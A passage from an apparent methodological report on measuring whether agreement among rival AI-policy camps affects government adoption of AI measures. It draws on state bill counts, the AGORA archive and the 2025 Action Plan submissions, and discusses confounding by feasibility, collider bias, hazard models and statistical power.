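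Statistical significance was even less stable. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the effect of neighbours was not significant with 30 adopting states, then became significant, lost significance at around 40 and regained it in the final model with 48. For anti-hazing laws, the effect of earlier adopters' ideology was significant only when 16 to 19 states had adopted.

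Most AI laws have far fewer than 20 adopters. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted two states with frontier safety laws in July 2026, California and New York, and a third, Illinois, where the legislature had passed one. Any estimate of what drives those laws describes the first adopters, who may differ from the states that follow. Mallinson and Jansa agree, and think researchers should study AI policy throughout its spread but shouldn't draw general conclusions from the early part. Their figure of 20 is only a rough guide because all 83 of their policies eventually succeeded, which is the kind of sample that Karch and colleagues criticised.

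The safest entry for the comparison set is therefore "not adopted by 1 December 2026", always with the date. "Never" is a judgement about the future, which is defensible for a particular bill, because legislative sessions end, but much less so for a measure. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Bills from 2025 could carry over in 23 of those states but had expired in the other 21. Measures from the expired bills could return in new ones, as SB 1047's whistleblower protections did in SB 53.

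### State bills

Bills are the obvious place to look for failed measures because legislatures record every bill introduced. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, or 16 per cent. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144, or 12 per cent. On average, fewer than 15 per cent of state bills on all subjects become law, so AI bills pass at about the usual rate.

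But 12 per cent is a poor base rate for most of the measures in the plans. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items for AI education. Of the 144 laws of 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates (some only set up a study group) and 22 bound only public bodies. The other 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

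A fairer denominator for those 28 is the number of bills aimed at companies. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracked 589 AI bills focused on the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Dividing 28 by 589 gives about 5 per cent. This figure is rough because the two organisations sort bills differently, but it is a better starting point than 12 per cent for a rule that AI companies must obey.

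Counts also depend on their date. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), dated 21 November, lists 136 laws enacted out of 1,136 bills. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that 26 of the year's laws directly regulated AI companies and that 81 per cent did not, which fits the November total of 136. A November count leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December and is among the two or three state laws most relevant to the plans.

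Other organisations get different totals for the same months. The Free State Foundation, a think tank, repeats NCSL's figures in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Brennen's centre at New York University (NYU) counts only laws, as does the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, in *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites a Stanford University count of laws alongside a total for bills.

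| Period | Bills | Laws | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, to 21 November | 1,136 | 136 | MultiState |
| 2025, full year | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| 2025, full year | Over 1,000 | – | NCSL |
| 2025, full year | – | 150 | Stanford |
| 2025, full year | – | 159 | NYU |
| 2026, to 20 March | Over 800 | – | NCSL |
| 2026, to June | More than 1,500 | – | Quoted by Mondaq |
| 2026, to 30 June | – | 84 | Transparency Coalition |
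| 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 | NYU |

Dividing NYU's 109 laws by Mondaq's 1,500 bills does not show that the adoption rate fell to 7 per cent, because the two figures come from different sources and ten of the 21 states that had yet to enact an AI law in 2026 were still in session on 1 July. NYU had counted 121 laws by the same date in 2025, so the number of laws was down by a tenth.

Copied bills cause a different problem, because the adoption rate depends on what counts as a case. Brennen counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026, of which 14 became law. Most of those 14 build on two laws that California and New York passed the year before. The adoption rate is below 14 per cent if each bill is a case. It is 28 per cent if each state is a case, because 14 of the 50 states enacted one, and 100 per cent if the measure itself is the case, because at least one state adopted it.

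The state is usually the best unit for a study of state laws. A legislature that considers six near-identical bills and passes one has adopted the measure, so the other five aren't failures. Even so, 14 states copying two templates aren't 14 independent tests. A standard correction divides the number of cases n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is how closely their outcomes move together. If 100 bills are all versions of one idea and ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as two unrelated bills:

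100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

### The AGORA archive

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) covers more kinds of document than a bill tracker does. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, uses it to collect the full text of laws, regulations, standards and company policies, with thematic tags and a filter for whether a government enacted them. An analyst can find every recent bill in Congress on a topic such as incident reporting, including those that were not enacted.

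According to ETO's *Documentation*, the archive covers recent AI legislation in Congress comprehensively but leans towards the United States, and ETO warns against drawing broad conclusions about China or Britain from the relatively few documents it holds. The archive excludes general laws that also apply to AI, so it would not record a court ruling that held a developer liable under ordinary negligence law, though such a ruling might satisfy a camp that wanted clearer liability. Software drafts some of the summaries, and ETO flags those that no person has checked.

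ETO doesn't prioritise storing successive versions of a bill, so an analyst working from an archive of final texts could conclude that SB 53's transparency duties entered the agenda half a year earlier than they did. ETO also adds documents several times a month, so a study should report its download date to let others reproduce its denominator.

### Ten thousand replies to the White House

The White House received 10,068 submissions on its AI Action Plan and later published them. It released the plan on 23 July 2025. The submissions are the closest thing in AI policy to a ready-made comparison set because they are dated proposals made to one government before one decision, and they include proposals that the government ignored.

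Counting the measures proposed in the submissions takes a lot of work, because one submission may ask for forty things and another for none, and thousands of people may make the same request. The Institute for Progress has published a searchable database of recommendations extracted from the submissions, which solves part of this problem. Whoever extracts the recommendations, by hand or with a language model, still has to decide when two differently worded requests are for the same measure. A second person should repeat that work on a random sample.

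The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, which roughly limits the adoption rate. If the submissions contained 1,000 distinct measures and each action matched one of them, the rate would be about 9 per cent. Vague requests push the rate above this limit because one action can match many of them. For example, an action to fund research on AI interpretability will match every request for "investment in AI safety". A rate well above 10 per cent would therefore be a reason to check how specific the extracted recommendations are.

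Copyright is a useful test of the coding. OpenAI's submission asked the government to protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and many artists and writers asked for the reverse. The July plan contains no action on the subject, so both requests belong in the comparison set as failures, although only one could have succeeded. Opposite requests like these cap the adoption rate for contested subjects because at least one must fail. Convergent measures have no such cap, so some gap in their favour would appear even if officials chose between the rival requests at random.

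The submissions also lean towards what respondents thought this administration would accept. The plan consists mostly of instructions to agencies, so each action should count as an announcement until an agency has issued the order, rule or funding call in question, and start at grade 2 only then.

### Twelve ideas from April 2023

A list written before governments took up AI seriously is less exposed to reverse causality than any reply to a consultation. A convenient example is *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), published on 17 April 2023, six months before Biden's executive order on AI and ten months before SB 1047. Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He described the opinions as tentative and not his employer's, and said he thought the United States generally over-regulates. He chose the ideas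 for their expected effect on the outcome of transformative AI, not for their chances in Congress.

Several of the 12 ideas combine more than one measure. The first, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), would control the export to anyone of models above some threshold, such as the computing power that $1 billion could then buy, and would also restrict access to them over the internet. The table codes the status of the main action in each idea as of 1 December 2026. Federal and state decisions have separate columns because the list was addressed to the United States as a whole.

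| Idea | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Adopted and revoked, twice | – |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Bill pending | – |
| 3. Chip tracking, licences for large clusters | Reports on clusters, revoked; no licence | – |
| 4. Licences to develop frontier models | Reports on training runs, revoked; no licence | – |
| 5. Information security duties | No binding duty | Weaker version in force (California) |
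| 6. Safety testing duties | Voluntary; bill pending | Audit bill passed (Illinois) |
| 7. Funding for alignment and interpretability research | Executive action | – |
| 8. Funding for defensive security research | Executive action | – |
| 9. Antitrust safe harbour for safety work | Not adopted | – |
| 10. Incident reporting | Bills pending | In force (California) |
| 11. Clearer liability for AI harms | Bill pending | Narrow version in force (California) |
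| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Bill pending | Vetoed (California, 2024) |

Some of these codes need explaining. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that controlled exports of the most advanced closed models, and announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A later set of controls, on two Anthropic models, ended around the start of July 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also dates the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act, the pending bill under idea 12, to 23 July.

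The pending chip security bill could move quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and that legislators were circulating text from the Chip Security Act for that purpose. If the chip security measure passes in December, idea 2 will change from a failure to a success a few weeks after the cut-off date. In November the Commerce Department also issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule covers who may rent chips and doesn't track where the chips are, though a generous coder might still match it to idea 3.

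Some state measures are coded generously. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't set a security standard. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California liability rule that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The rule clarifies only that point of law.

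The adoption rate for this one list depends heavily on the definition:

- No idea is yet a federal statute, so the strictest rate is 0 of 12.
- Three ideas (5, 10 and 11) are binding somewhere in the country, at least in a weak form, which gives 25 per cent.
- Six are in effect in some form if voluntary testing and research funding count, or 50 per cent.
- Nine have reached some grade at some time, including those that the government later revoked, or 75 per cent.

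These are all honest ways of scoring the same 12 ideas, so a writer could quote 75 per cent to present the list as prophetic or zero to show that Washington ignored it. This is the strongest practical argument for deciding which grade counts as adoption before looking up any outcomes.

Even an early list can partly reflect the government's agenda. Four days before Muehlhauser published, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had opened a consultation on audits and assessments of AI systems, so testing was already on the agenda when he proposed it. The National Science Foundation had also announced a research programme on safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. A foundation can also pay people to promote the ideas on its staff's list, so a later adoption might reflect several years of grants and have little to do with how many camps agreed.

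A better source would be a longer list from the same period, such as the database of 443 AI policy ideas that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gathered between mid-2022 and early 2023 from reports, shared documents and private correspondence. It includes ideas that its compilers thought unclear or infeasible, which a comparison set needs. But it drew heavily on people who work on AI governance out of concern for the long-term future, so it may be missing measures that only their opponents wanted. Ideas from private papers can't count as public endorsements, though they can still serve as measures that governments might have adopted.

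### Ideas that never reach a government

A measure can also fail so early that no bill or consultation reply records it. For example, a research group may drop a licensing proposal after a senator's aide tells them informally that the senator will never take it up. "Two Faces of Power" (1962), by the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz, argues that studying only the decisions officials make misses the power people exercise by keeping an issue from coming up. They do this by shaping the values and procedures that decide which subjects are open for discussion. Bachrach and Baratz wrote about these *nondecisions* in a follow-up article the next year.

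Critics replied that this is impossible to study, since there is no limit to the things that didn't happen. Matthew Crenson found a partial answer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949, and Gary did so in 1962. The towns had similar pollution, but Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the subject off Gary's agenda for years, without U.S. Steel having to do very much. East Chicago's law was evidence that the issue could have come up in Gary.

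In AI policy, a measure under debate in Brussels or Sacramento but not in Washington belongs in the comparison set for Washington. Published plans are another source, because they contain dated proposals that rival camps endorse and no legislator introduces. MIRI's draft treaty would be an example if no government ever formally proposes it. Leaving such measures out makes agreed measures seem more likely to be adopted than they are. If rival camps agree on 30 measures, legislators introduce 15 and governments adopt 6, the adoption rate is 40 per cent among bills but 20 per cent among all agreed measures. The list should also record the stage at which each measure stopped, because a measure that no legislator will sponsor has failed for different reasons from one that a governor vetoes.

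### Drawing issues at random

Combining all these sources would give several thousand entries, too many to grade carefully. The list would also still favour measures recorded in places that are easy to search. Sampling helps with both problems.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a study of lobbying in Washington, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew lobbyists at random from official disclosure reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked each about the most recent issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, many of them obscure. The researchers followed these issues for four years and found that policy had not changed at all on roughly six in ten. A sample of new statutes would have included none of those.

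The same design would work for AI, since lobbyists must disclose the subjects on which they lobby Congress. But it would miss issues on which nobody employs a lobbyist, including much of what small research groups want. One fix is to draw part of the sample from lobbyists' answers and part from lists such as Rethink Priorities', and to grade the two parts separately.

The sample has to be large, because adoption is rare. Suppose governments adopt 12 per cent of ordinary measures and agreement doubles that to 24 per cent, which would be a huge effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the analyst needs this many measures in each group:

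(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.12² ≈ 157

If the base rate is 5 per cent, roughly the rate for bills aimed at companies, detecting a rise to 10 per cent takes about 430 measures in each group. The six documents contain at most a few dozen measures that rivals share, so a comparison limited to them could detect only a very large effect.

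## Separating an effect of agreement from feasibility

Rival camps and governments both favour easy measures, so even a list of several hundred measures wouldn't show whether agreement affects adoption. To find that out, an analyst has to compare measures that had the same chance of passing before any camp endorsed them.

### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists and economists often begin this kind of work with a causal diagram, a set of labelled points joined by arrows from causes to effects. The points in the diagram for this test are feasibility, agreement among rival camps, agenda entry and adoption.

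In the causal diagram, arrows run from feasibility to agreement, agenda entry and adoption, because a feasible measure is easier for rivals to endorse, more likely to get a bill or a hearing, and more likely to pass. An arrow runs from agreement to agenda entry because a legislator may introduce a bill after noticing that rival groups want it. Another runs from agreement directly to adoption because agreement may also help later, for example by persuading a hesitant governor to sign. The last arrow runs from agenda entry to adoption.

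The causal claim is about the two arrows that leave agreement. Without them, agreement and adoption would still be associated, because feasibility raises both. An analyst can remove that part of the association by comparing equally feasible measures.

The analysis should not control for agenda entry, because agreement might affect adoption partly by getting measures onto the agenda. Comparing only measures with the same agenda status would remove that part of the effect. It would also create a new, false association between agreement and feasibility.

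Government attention can also lead camps to agree. Causal diagrams don't allow loops, so the analyst has to separate agenda entry before the camps agreed from agenda entry afterwards. If a government took up a measure before the camps converged on it, agenda entry may have caused their agreement, and she should compare the measure with others on the agenda in the month they converged. If the government took it up afterwards, agenda entry may be a result of the agreement, and she should not adjust for it.

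### An example with 120 measures

Suppose people have proposed 120 measures, 60 feasible and 60 not. Governments adopt half of the feasible ones and a tenth of the infeasible ones, regardless of what the plans contain. Rival camps agree on 40 feasible measures and 10 infeasible ones.

| | Convergent: adopted | Rate | Not convergent: adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 20 of 40 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
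| Infeasible | 1 of 10 | 10% | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| All measures | 21 of 50 | 42% | 15 of 70 | 21% |

Convergent measures pass twice as often as the rest, although agreement has no effect on whether a measure passes. The gap exists because 80 per cent of the convergent measures are feasible, against 29 per cent of the others. There is no gap among feasible measures alone or among infeasible ones alone.

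To get a single figure, the analyst can work out what the adoption rate would be if rivals agreed on every measure, then do the same for agreement on none. She takes the rate in each feasibility group and weights it by that group's share of all 120 measures:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The answer is 30 per cent in both cases, so the estimated effect of agreement is zero, as it should be.

She would not have found the problem with a significance test, because such tests assess whether chance could explain a gap, and chance didn't produce this one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the raw 21-point gap runs from about 4 to 37 points, which excludes zero.

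### Keeping only the measures on the agenda

An analyst who finds the full list too laborious might start with the measures before a legislature on the first day of her study. Suppose these were all 60 feasible measures and the 10 infeasible ones on which rivals had converged. The other 50 infeasible measures were not before a legislature that day, but governments later adopted five of them.

Her sample now has 50 convergent measures, of which 21 (42 per cent) pass, and 20 others, of which 10 (50 per cent) pass. Agreement therefore appears to reduce a measure's chance of passing.

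Measures in this example reach the agenda either because they are feasible or because rivals agree on them. Any measure on the agenda without agreement must therefore be feasible, while one with agreement may be one of the ten weak measures that got there only because rivals agreed. The sample thus compares a group in which every measure is feasible with one in which a fifth are not. Statisticians call a variable like agenda entry, which two others affect, a *collider*, and the distortion from selecting on it *collider bias*.

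The same mistake can hide a real effect. If infeasible measures in the example could pass only by reaching the agenda, agreement would increase adoption, because it would put ten of them on the agenda and one would become law. An analyst who sampled from the agenda would still find that 42 per cent of measures with agreement were adopted, against 50 per cent of those without, and would conclude that agreement reduces adoption.

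Research on lobbying in the European Union may have a similar problem. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 1,043 organisations' positions on 112 disputed issues in 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what businesses wanted. But the researchers also argue that the Commission proposes a change only when it expects enough support to pass it. Their sample therefore excludes proposals that business opposition kept off the agenda, and they acknowledge that businesses may be quite successful at keeping proposals off it.

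*Measuring lobbying success spatially*, a companion article by Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), indicates how selected the sample is. The outcome matched what would have applied without an agreement in only 18 of the 112 issues. In the Washington study that drew its issues from lobbyists' reports, policy stayed the same on about six in ten issues. The two political systems differ, so only part of that contrast comes from sampling.

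Dür and colleagues accept that an organisation can get its way through luck, but argue that luck alone wouldn't produce a significant link between success and type of organisation. That holds for random chance but not for feasibility, which can favour the same side every time. By their own account, the Commission wants new regulation for its own reasons, so citizen groups that want regulation would do well even if officials never listened to them.

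### Scoring feasibility in advance

In the 120-measure example, the analyst knows which measures are feasible. In practice, she has to estimate feasibility using only information from before the first camp's endorsement. Otherwise, her estimate may include effects of the endorsement.

Earlier bills are the easiest evidence of feasibility to find. She can record whether a legislature had considered the measure before, how far it got and how large the majorities were. She can also check whether the same duty already exists in another industry. Laws protecting whistleblowers in finance, or requiring airlines to report accidents, show that legislators will accept such duties, and AI campaigners had no part in passing them. But a new measure has no earlier bills, so a register of AI chips would score low because nobody needed one ten years ago.

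Feasibility is defined as a probability, so forecasts come closest to measuring it. Ideally, just before a plan appeared, forecasters would estimate each measure's chance of passing within 24 months. Prediction markets covered a few prominent bills, including SB 1047, but not dozens of separate measures. Asking forecasters now to imagine that it is October 2024 is a poor substitute, because they know what happened next. CFG's tractability ratings are useful for measures that other camps endorsed later, but not for CFG's own endorsements, because CFG chose its twenty options partly on those ratings.

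Companies' stated positions are informative because AI developers are usually the best-funded opponents of a measure. The pledges that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, more than a year before *A Narrow Path* appeared, show some of what they would accept. The many replies to the White House's 2025 consultation show later positions. However, companies adjust their stated positions to the bills under consideration. A firm that expects a strict law may start supporting a mild one in response to political pressure that the plans may have helped create.

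Cost is hard to use as an indicator of feasibility because legislative staff normally estimate it only after somebody has written a bill, so the figures are missing for measures that never reached a legislature. If the analyst drops measures with no estimate, she is again sampling only from the agenda. A crude grade for every measure (no new staff, a new office, a new agency) is better than a precise sum for some of them.

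The researcher then has to combine these indicators into a feasibility score without tuning the weights to her results. She could fit the weights on another subject, such as state bills on data privacy, and apply them to AI. She can test the score on measures that no camp endorsed. If high-scoring measures don't pass more often than low-scoring ones, the score isn't measuring feasibility.

Adjusting for a fairly good feasibility score, such as one that correctly labels four out of five of the 120 measures as feasible or infeasible, still leaves much of the confounding by feasibility.

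| Analyst's label | Convergent: adoption rate | Not convergent: adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 48% | 35% |
| Infeasible | 30% | 14% |
| Weighted average | 39% | 24% |

Her adjustment reduces the false gap from 21 points to 15. A gap remains because each of her groups still contains mislabelled measures, and the feasible measures in each group are more likely to be convergent. The table still looks persuasive because agreement seems to help in both groups.

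A 1959 argument about smoking shows how to judge how much hidden feasibility it would take to explain a result. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered the suggestion that some unknown trait caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so if the trait was the whole explanation, it had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name such a trait. Governments might adopt measures that rival AI camps agree on at twice the rate of other measures. Feasibility could explain that whole difference if feasible measures were only somewhat more than twice as common among the shared measures as among the rest, which is likely.

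### A month-by-month model

The calculations so far treat agreement as fixed, although camps converge on a measure at a particular date. Counting earlier months as months of agreement produces the immortal time bias found in the study of Oscar winners. A *discrete-time hazard model* avoids this by dividing the record into months and estimating the chance of adoption in each. For measure i in month t, a simple version is

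log(hᵢₜ / (1 − hᵢₜ)) = αₜ + βCᵢₜ + γFᵢ + δWᵢₜ

- hᵢₜ is the *hazard*, the probability that a government adopts the measure in that month, given that it hasn't done so already. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of adoption.
- αₜ is the *baseline hazard*. It allows the chance of adoption to rise or fall as a measure gets older, whoever endorses it.
- Cᵢₜ is 0 until enough rival camps have endorsed the measure and 1 from the next month on. Its coefficient, β, is the effect in dispute.
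- Fᵢ is the feasibility score, which the analyst fixes before the first endorsement, and γ says how much it matters.
- Wᵢₜ is 1 while a policy window is open for the measure, for example after a relevant accident, and δ is the effect of the window.

Suppose a measure has a 1 per cent chance of adoption each month, and β is 0.69, which doubles the odds. With agreement, the monthly chance is just under 2 per cent. Over two years, the chance of adoption is about 21 per cent without agreement and 38 per cent with it.

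A measure drops out of the data once a government adopts it, and the measures still in the data in a given month are the *risk set*. According to Mallinson and Jansa, studies of how policies spread usually start tracking a policy when the first government adopts it. Doing so here would ruin the test, because a measure that no government ever adopted would never enter the data. Tracking should start when somebody first proposes the measure.

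The model leaves out agenda entry for the reasons given above, so the analyst can instead account for government attention that came before agreement by matching measures within the risk set. Each time rivals agree on a measure, she selects others that have similar scores and the same agenda status that month but no agreement yet, and follows them all from then on. For example, three camps had endorsed SB 53's whistleblower protections by April 2025, if the jointly written TIME essay counts. The analyst would compare those protections with other measures already pending in a legislature that spring. Comparing them with ideas not yet written into a bill would wrongly attribute three months of earlier legislative progress to the camps' agreement.

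Hidden differences in feasibility can also make agreement look less useful than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of feasible and infeasible measures, and that each month a feasible measure has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and an infeasible one a 0.5 per cent chance. After two years, governments have adopted most of the feasible measures, which make up only a quarter of those still waiting. If rivals then agree on some of the remaining measures, they are choosing from a mostly infeasible group. An analyst who measured feasibility poorly and compared the adoption rate of these measures with that of newer ones would conclude that agreement was useless.

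### Checks that should find nothing

Because nobody can measure feasibility perfectly, the analyst also needs tests for what she has missed. A *placebo test* looks for an effect where agreement could not have caused one. If she finds one, something other than agreement is producing it.

Agreement can't cause an adoption that came before it. The analyst could therefore take only the adoptions from 2023 and 2024 and check whether governments had already adopted a larger share of the measures on which rivals converged in 2025 or later. In the 120-measure example, suppose governments made half their adoptions before 2025 and rivals agreed on nothing until then. Governments would already have adopted 21 per cent of the measures that rivals were going to agree on, against 11 per cent of the rest. This is the same twofold gap as in the full record, and it would correctly suggest that agreement isn't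 the cause. The test is a little too harsh, however. Camps sometimes endorse a law because it has passed, which raises the early gap even if agreement also has an effect later.

Another check uses governments that the authors could not have influenced. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two months before the earliest of the six documents, so those documents can't have caused its requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents. If distant governments also adopt the measures that American camps agree on, a shared cause such as low cost is more likely. Suppose these measures pass 20 percentage points more often than others where the authors were active, and 15 points more often where they had no contacts. The 5-point difference might be due to agreement.

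That subtraction assumes that the same measures are feasible everywhere, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the plans don't influence the distant governments. But anyone can read the plans online, and a government may copy a law from California without knowing which groups supported it. Influence by either route would make the subtraction understate the effect.

The analyst can also check the trend before the camps agreed. A measure passes only once in any one place, so adoption has no earlier trend, but the number of states with a related bill does. If 2, 4 and 8 states had such bills in the three half-years before the agreement, and 16 had them in the half-year after, the number was already doubling every half-year. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the eight new states to agreement. If the trend was flat beforehand and then rose, agreement is a more plausible cause,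 though an accident in the same month could have caused both the rise and the agreement.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a placebo test with few measures often has too little statistical power to detect an effect.

### Winning by agreeing with someone influential

Governments may also adopt a camp's measures because someone more powerful wants them. Political scientists have argued for a decade over a similar claim about ordinary American voters.

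In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. They recorded whether each change happened within four years, estimated support for it among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and scored how the major interest groups lined up on it.

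Gilens and Page found that middle-income support predicted policy well on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they put middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups in one model, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. They explained that middle-income Americans often got what they wanted, but mostly when the affluent wanted it too. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015) quotes the original article's statement that ordinary citizens may be "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory".

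A law that AI camps recommended could pass because a large developer wanted it, so the hazard model would need another term for the positions of companies and leading legislators. Gilens and Page also recognized that how often a lobby wins is a good measure of its influence only if the lobby chooses its positions without regard to its chances.

Their method drew several objections. The two income groups usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.94 between their levels of support, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with similar correlations and a true coefficient of 0.41 for middle-income citizens. The method still estimated their influence at about zero in more than a fifth of his trials. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, middle-income people got their preferred outcome roughly as often as the affluent did. The model explained only about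 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens replied that correlated variables make estimates less precise but don't bias them, and that the simulation was at fault. Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of his simulated datasets, the ones that resembled the real data in certain ways, and this had pulled the estimates towards zero. Without that filter, and without converting the outcome to yes or no, fewer than 1 per cent of trials gave a result near zero. Gilens's reply answers the simulation result but doesn't address the finding about how often each group wins when they disagree.

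In a separate exchange, Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where middle-income and rich people differ, policy ends up about where it would if officials represented only the middle. If 60 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other support a proposal, for example, majorities of both want it to pass. Gilens answered that a group can benefit by coincidence without having influence. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns replied that a gap in support between two groups doesn't imply that government represents them unequally.

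The most recent criticism is the most useful for a study of AI plans. Because the groups agreed so often, and cases of agreement can't show whose opinion counted, Gilens had also analysed only the proposals on which they differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found that this selection creates a false result. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass. Selecting on disagreement and then pooling these proposals with those the poor liked more reduced the apparent influence of the poor and inflated that of the affluent.

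Enns tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets in which the richest and poorest groups had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method gave the poor a coefficient of −0.01 and the affluent 0.49, close to what Gilens had reported. When Enns balanced the two kinds of proposal, the estimates became 0.30 and 0.34. He then simulated data in which only the affluent had influence, and the balanced estimates were still nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.32. So the data can't show which group policy followed. Enns did find that policy responded to the public as a whole about as strongly as to interest groups.

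Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals the affluent prefer may pass more often because the proposals poorer people favour face a harder political environment. That would be a difference in feasibility. In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the methodological point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, since richer people probably do have more influence. Enns replied that these data can't support the stronger claim at stake, that officials ignore everybody else.

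Enns's simulations give analysts of AI policy a reason not to follow Gilens in studying only the measures on which a camp and a major company disagree. They also suggest that if two camps nearly always endorse the same measures, no statistical method will separate their influence.

### What 30 to 50 measures can show

The debate over Gilens and Page rests on 1,779 cases. The six AI documents supply perhaps 30 to 50 measures precise enough to code. Suppose half are convergent, and governments adopt 40 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. If p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of measures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is approximately

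(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The last column below gives the chance that a study of each size would find a statistically significant gap if the true adoption rates were 40 and 20 per cent.

| Measures | Convergent adopted | Others adopted | Interval for the 20-point gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | −12 to +52 points | 22% |
| 40 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | −8 to +48 points | 28% |
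| 50 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 | −5 to +45 points | 33% |
| 200 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | +8 to +32 points | 88% |

With 50 measures, the data would be consistent with anything from a slight harm to a very large benefit. The study would miss a real doubling of the adoption rate two times out of three. Any significant gap it reported would almost certainly be larger than the true one, because only gaps of about 25 points or more would reach significance. Journals and campaigners are also more likely to circulate that result than the results of the two in three studies that found nothing.

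These figures are optimistic because they ignore feasibility. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of r, separating their effects leaves about as much information as a sample 1 − r² times the size. Feasibility and agreement have a correlation of about 0.5 in the 120-measure example, so 50 measures would provide about as much information as 37. At Gilens and Page's uncorrected correlation of 0.94, their 1,779 questions would provide about as much as 207. Even with all 120 measures and perfect knowledge of feasibility, the interval around the true effect of zero would run from roughly −17 to +17 points.

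Small groups can also make the effect impossible to estimate. The example has only ten convergent infeasible measures, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing, so there is a 35 per cent chance that none passes. If none does, a hazard model that estimates a separate effect of agreement for infeasible measures has no finite estimate, because the best fit is an infinitely negative effect. Statisticians call this *perfect separation*. Mallinson and Jansa encountered it for some policies when they used only the earliest adoptions. For five policies with only a handful of adopters, the estimated effect of neighbouring states was around −100, which has no sensible interpretation. They report that, as journal reviewers, they have seen early studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50.

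A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each variable in such a model. At an adoption rate of 12 per cent, 50 measures yield six adoptions, too few for even one variable. A model with terms for agreement, feasibility and a policy window would need about 250 measures, before counting the baseline.

The analyst can get more cases by following each measure through all 50 states. Thirty measures then give 1,500 cases, but these are not independent, because states copy one another and agreement among the camps on a measure is the same in every state. Under the correction for clustered cases used earlier for copied bills, they are equivalent to about 139 independent cases if the outcomes for one measure have a correlation of 0.2 across states, and about 435 if the correlation is 0.05. Detecting a rise in adoption from 12 to 24 per cent takes about 314 independent cases in total,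 so whether the 50 states provide enough evidence depends on how much they copy one another.

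## What documents can show about who influenced whom

Thirty to fifty measures are too few for a statistical model to isolate an effect of agreement, so an analyst also has to look at how individual decisions came about. The drafts, submissions, hearing papers and speeches that governments leave behind occasionally show officials taking something from a plan, but more often they show only that officials could have done so.

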